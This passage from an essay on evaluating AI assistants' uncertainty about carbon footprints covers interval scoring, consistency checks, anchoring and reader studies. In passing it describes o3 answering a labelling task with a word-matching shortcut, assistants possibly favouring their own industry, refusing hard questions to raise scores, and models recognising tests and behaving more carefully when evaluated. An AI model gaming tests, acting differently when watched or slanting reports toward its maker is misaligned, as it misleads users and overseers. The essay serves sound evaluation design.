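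Another approach is to test whether an assistant knows how sure the experts are. Many statements in IPCC reports are labelled as low, medium, high or very high confidence, depending on the evidence and on how far experts agree. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements and tested whether three models could guess the labels of 300. Random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-4 got up to 47%, and three people without climate expertise got 36%. All three models tended to overestimate the confidence of statements labelled low or medium.

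The same researchers tested newer models in a follow-up, *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% right on its own and 89.3% with web search. The researchers conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC's reports are online, with each label in brackets after the statement, so the model may have looked up the answers.

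More reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% without reasoning, 45.0% with a little and 35.7% with a budget of 768 tokens. At the maximum budget of 24,576 tokens, it got 41.7% again.

A model can also get some answers from the wording alone. OpenAI's o3 declined to label the 300 statements directly and wrote a short program that chose labels by looking for words such as "suggest" and "unlikely". The program contained no information about the climate, yet it got 40.7% right, more than the human volunteers. A small language model that the researchers had trained on other ClimateX statements got 53.7%, more than any larger model without search.

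A perfect score would show that an assistant agrees with the IPCC about the strength of the evidence, but not that it can put a sensible range around a number. There also seems to be no similar set of expert labels for product footprints.

Disagreement among experts would limit what a test scored against their answers could measure. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when experts disagree widely, even an expert scores badly against the majority's answer. Suppose that experts split 55 to 45 on each of 100 questions. Another expert from the same group would match the majority about 55 times, and coin flips would match it about 50 times. A gap of five is well within the range of chance, so testers couldn't tell the expert from someone guessing at random. Testers should therefore collect several expert answers to each question and score one expert against the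 others, to see what score an expert gets.

### Scoring width and misses together

Once a tester has an answer key, there is still the question of how to score a range, since coverage alone rewards ranges that are too wide to be useful. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore also used the interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain for forecasts of COVID-19 deaths:

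interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the range misses

Here α is the share of true values that should fall outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so the score multiplies the distance of any miss by 20. Lower scores are better. Because footprints differ so much in size, it makes sense to measure width and distance on a logarithmic scale. In log10 units, a range whose top is ten times its bottom has a width of 1, whether it runs from 1 to 10 grams or from 1 to 10 tonnes.

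If the true value is 10 kg, four different 90% ranges score as follows:

| Range (kg) | Width | Miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 to 9 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| 0.01 to 10,000 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 8.26 |

The range of 2 to 4 kg is falsely precise, and nearly all of its score comes from the miss (20 × 0.398 = 7.96). The range of 0.01 to 10,000 kg contains the true value but would be useless to a shopper, and its score comes entirely from its width. Coverage would rate each range the same as a much better one, since 3 to 9 kg also misses the true value and 3 to 30 kg also contains it.

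With a multiplier of 20, an assistant gets its lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting an honest 90% range. Suppose it raises the top of its range by 0.01. This adds 0.01 to its score on every question, but subtracts 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 whenever the true value lies above the top. The change lowers the expected score only if the chance of that is more than 0.01 ÷ 0.2, or 5%. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance above the top and, by the same reasoning, a 5% chance below the bottom. Statisticians call a score "proper" when honest reporting gives the best expected result.

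The score can differ between models with similar coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko found that GPT-5.4's ranges contained the answer slightly more often than GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5.1 had the better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still missed about a third of the answers.

A single score means little, because an assistant that gives a range as narrow as 9.9 to 10.1 kg will sometimes be right by luck. Logarithms also don't work for zero or negative footprints, which credits for by-products can produce. A tester can then use ordinary units and divide by a fixed amount, which for a fuel could be petrol's 92 g per megajoule.

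The score also ignores where in the range the true value falls. If it is 10 kg, ranges of 1 to 10 and 10 to 100 both score 1.0. Bracher and colleagues describe a weighted version that includes the central value. With a single 90% range, it is:

weighted score = (0.5 × error of the central value + 0.05 × interval score) ÷ 1.5

An assistant that says "10 kg, with a range of 3 to 30" scores 0.03, while one that gives the same range with a central value of 28 kg scores 0.18.

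### Catching contradictions

If two of an assistant's answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a tester can see this without knowing the true value. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested models' forecasts against ten logical rules. For example, if event A can happen only when event B does, A can't be more likely than B. Models that broke the rules less tended to forecast more accurately. For some rules, such as those on conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9.

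Footprints have to follow similar rules. If beef causes 30 kg CO2e per kilogram, it must also cause 3 kg per 100-gram patty and 13.6 kg per pound. A tester can ask for all three, in several wordings, and convert the answers to the same unit. It helps to ask each question a few times first, because an assistant may answer the same question differently each time. The wordings must also mean the same thing. "Burger" might include the bun, so a higher figure for a burger than for a patty isn't a contradiction.

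The parts of a footprint should add up to the total, as the farm, mill and bakery do in the bread study. *CF-RAG*'s checkers accepted sums between 99% and 101% of the total. Meinrenken and colleagues allowed 90% to 110%, and 33 of the 454 breakdowns that companies had supplied still failed.

The ends of the ranges usually shouldn't add up in this way. Suppose a product has three parts, each with a footprint of 1.0 ± 0.1 kg, and their errors are independent. The total is 3.0 kg, but the errors partly cancel, so its range is about ± 0.17 kg (0.1 × √3). An assistant that adds the ends would give ± 0.3 kg, which is too wide.

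Widening the boundary should never lower a total made up only of positive emissions. If an assistant estimates a loaf's emissions at 0.4 to 0.8 kg up to the bakery gate, both ends of its range should be at least as high when the tester includes the customer's freezer and toaster. The rule doesn't apply if the wider boundary adds credits, such as one for recycling the wrapper.

Models often break rules of this kind. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured an open Qwen model's confidence by how often 16 repeated answers agreed. They asked it questions that took two steps to answer, then gave it the answer to the first step and asked only for the second. The model should have been at least as confident about the easier question, but it was less confident in 31% of cases.

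But a model can pass these tests without knowing anything. When Matta and colleagues measured confidence using the model's own judgement of its answers, the model broke the rule only about 5% of the time, because it was nearly certain of almost everything. Similarly, an assistant that gave every product a footprint of 10 kg per kilogram would always pass the units test.

Training a model to be consistent may not make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy certain consistency rules. It did better on those rules but not on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Developers should therefore use consistency to find errors rather than as a training goal.

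Comparing an assistant's probabilities with a trusted average can reveal errors even when the individual true values are unknown. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to improve an overconfident model by comparing it with a weaker but better-calibrated one. For instance, suppose a reliable survey found that half of a shop's products have footprints above 10 kg, but an assistant gives a 10% chance of this for half of the products and a 70% chance for the rest. Its average is 40%, so its probabilities are too low overall. The method cut the calibration error of some small models by more than 40% on multiple-choice questions. It works only if the reference is trustworthy, and for disputed footprints the reference would also have to calculate footprints the right way.

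### Does a suggested figure or the industry's name change the answer?

Assistants may also be swayed by things that should make no difference. To test for this, one can mention an irrelevant number before asking for a footprint, such as "My neighbour picked 1 at random. How many kilograms of CO2e does this chair cause?" In another conversation, the neighbour picks 100. The effect is:

pull = log(ratio of the two answers) ÷ log(ratio of the two suggestions)

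If the assistant answers 5 kg when the suggested number is 1 and 8 kg when it is 100, the pull is log(1.6) ÷ log(100) = 0.10. A pull of 0 means the suggestion had no effect, and 1 means the answer moved in full proportion to it. The suggested number has to be obviously random, because a sensible assistant would take 100 kg into account if the user said it came from the manufacturer's report.

Testing whether an assistant favours its own industry is harder, because the evidence on AI differs from that on other industries. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing two reports that differ only in the industry. In one, an AI company's staff find that the median answer uses 0.24 Wh, excluding the energy used to train the model. In the other, a video company's staff find that the median minute of streaming uses 0.24 Wh, excluding the energy used to make the videos. The tester asks the assistant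 to summarise each report and records whether it mentions who measured the energy use, what they excluded and that the figure is a median.

If the assistant mentions the omission in 80 of 100 summaries about video but only 50 of 100 about AI, the 30-point gap is very unlikely to be chance, because the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points. The tester could also name the assistant's maker in some reports and a rival in others. Equal treatment isn't enough, though, since an assistant that repeated every company's press release without comment would pass this test.

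### What do readers believe afterwards?

Even if an assistant gives an excellent range, readers may ignore its width, as people did in the experiments on unemployment figures. A complete evaluation therefore also has to test how people interpret the range.

A tester could randomly assign people to four groups. One would see no answer, another a single number, another a range, and the last a range along with the choice that most affects it. Everyone would then give the lowest and highest values they find believable for a footprint calculated by a specified method. The tester can score these answers with the interval score used for the assistant's ranges. If a reply gives a range of 100 to 1,000 kg and its readers then believe the value is between 290 and 310, the reply has failed, even if the assistant was well calibrated.

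People should also make choices and receive a small payment for choosing well. Some choices should be easy, such as beef or beans for the climate. Others should be close, such as chicken or eggs, where the best answer may be that it depends on the producers. The test could also include a choice where it is worth finding out more first, such as the canteen's decision about its weekly beef meal. A reply that leads the manager to act without asking the supplier costs 1,500 euros on average, while one that scares the manager into doing nothing costs 15,500 euros. Only counting right and wrong choices would treat these two mistakes as equal.

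The group that sees no answer is necessary because many people already know that beef has a large footprint. If each person makes one choice, the study needs about 350 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 70% in the share who choose well. Even then, people may choose differently in an online study than in a shop.

### A combined evaluation

These tests compensate for some of one another's weaknesses, so it makes sense to run them together. This table gives a sample question for each:

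| Test | Sample question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed method | "What is this loaf's footprint from field to bakery gate, divided by mass? Give a 90% range." | Coverage and interval score |
| Declared total | "What footprint does the maker declare for this new laptop? Give a 90% range." | Coverage and interval score |
| Open question | "Is corn ethanol better for the climate than petrol?" | Share of separate estimates covered; whether the reply names land-use change |
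| Units and wording | "How much CO2e does a pound of beef cause?" and the same per kilogram | Largest answer ÷ smallest, after conversion |
| Parts and boundaries | "Break the loaf's footprint down by stage. Now include the customer's toaster." | Share of answers that break a rule |
| Suggested figure | "My neighbour picked 100 at random. What is this chair's footprint?" | Pull, from 0 to 1 |
| Own industry | "Summarise this company's energy report." | Difference in warnings between AI and other industries |
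| Readers | "What is the lowest and highest figure you would believe? Which meal would you choose?" | Readers' interval score; average cost of their choices |

Combining the scores into one total would be a mistake, as three invented assistants show. The first gives ranges whose top is only 10% above the bottom, and it misses nine times out of ten, typically by a factor of 1.6. The second always gives ranges whose top is a million times the bottom. The third gives ranges whose top is ten times the bottom, and it misses one time in ten, typically by a factor of 1.5.

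| Measure | Falsely precise | Over-hedging | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% ranges | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Average interval score | 3.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 |
| Largest ÷ smallest answer across units | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Pull of a suggested figure | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |

The good assistant is less consistent than the two bad ones, which are perfectly consistent, so a total score that gave enough weight to consistency would rank the two bad assistants above the good one.

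An assistant shouldn't be able to improve its score by answering only easy questions. A tester can prevent this by scoring each refusal as if the assistant had given a default range, such as one that contains the middle 90% of footprints in the product's category. Refusing then helps its score only when the assistant knows nothing useful about the product beyond its category.

Food, electronics and fuels should have separate results, because good coverage for laptops could hide poor coverage for beef in a combined score. Each category needs enough questions to give a reliable result. With 100 questions, an assistant whose true coverage is 90% will usually score between 84% and 96%.

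Whoever writes the answer key also influences what assistants learn. If every fixed-method question left out land-use change, developers who trained their assistants to do well on the test would teach them to leave it out too. The questions should therefore cover several defensible methods. Someone other than the assistant's maker should run any test on the AI industry's impact.

The most serious weakness is that a model may recognise the test. Hardly any ordinary user asks for a 90% range with mass allocation, so a model could answer such questions more carefully than everyday ones. A tester can ask about the same products in everyday language, have someone extract the ranges from the replies, and compare the two sets of scores. If the everyday scores are worse, the tester should publish those. If the scores are the same, the model may be equally careful with both sets of questions, or it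 may have recognised both as tests.

A stronger check is to score past conversations, with the users' permission, because the model couldn't have detected a test that nobody had planned yet. Most questions in those conversations will have no answer key, but testers can still look for contradictions, missing sources and ranges that are too narrow for the published evidence.
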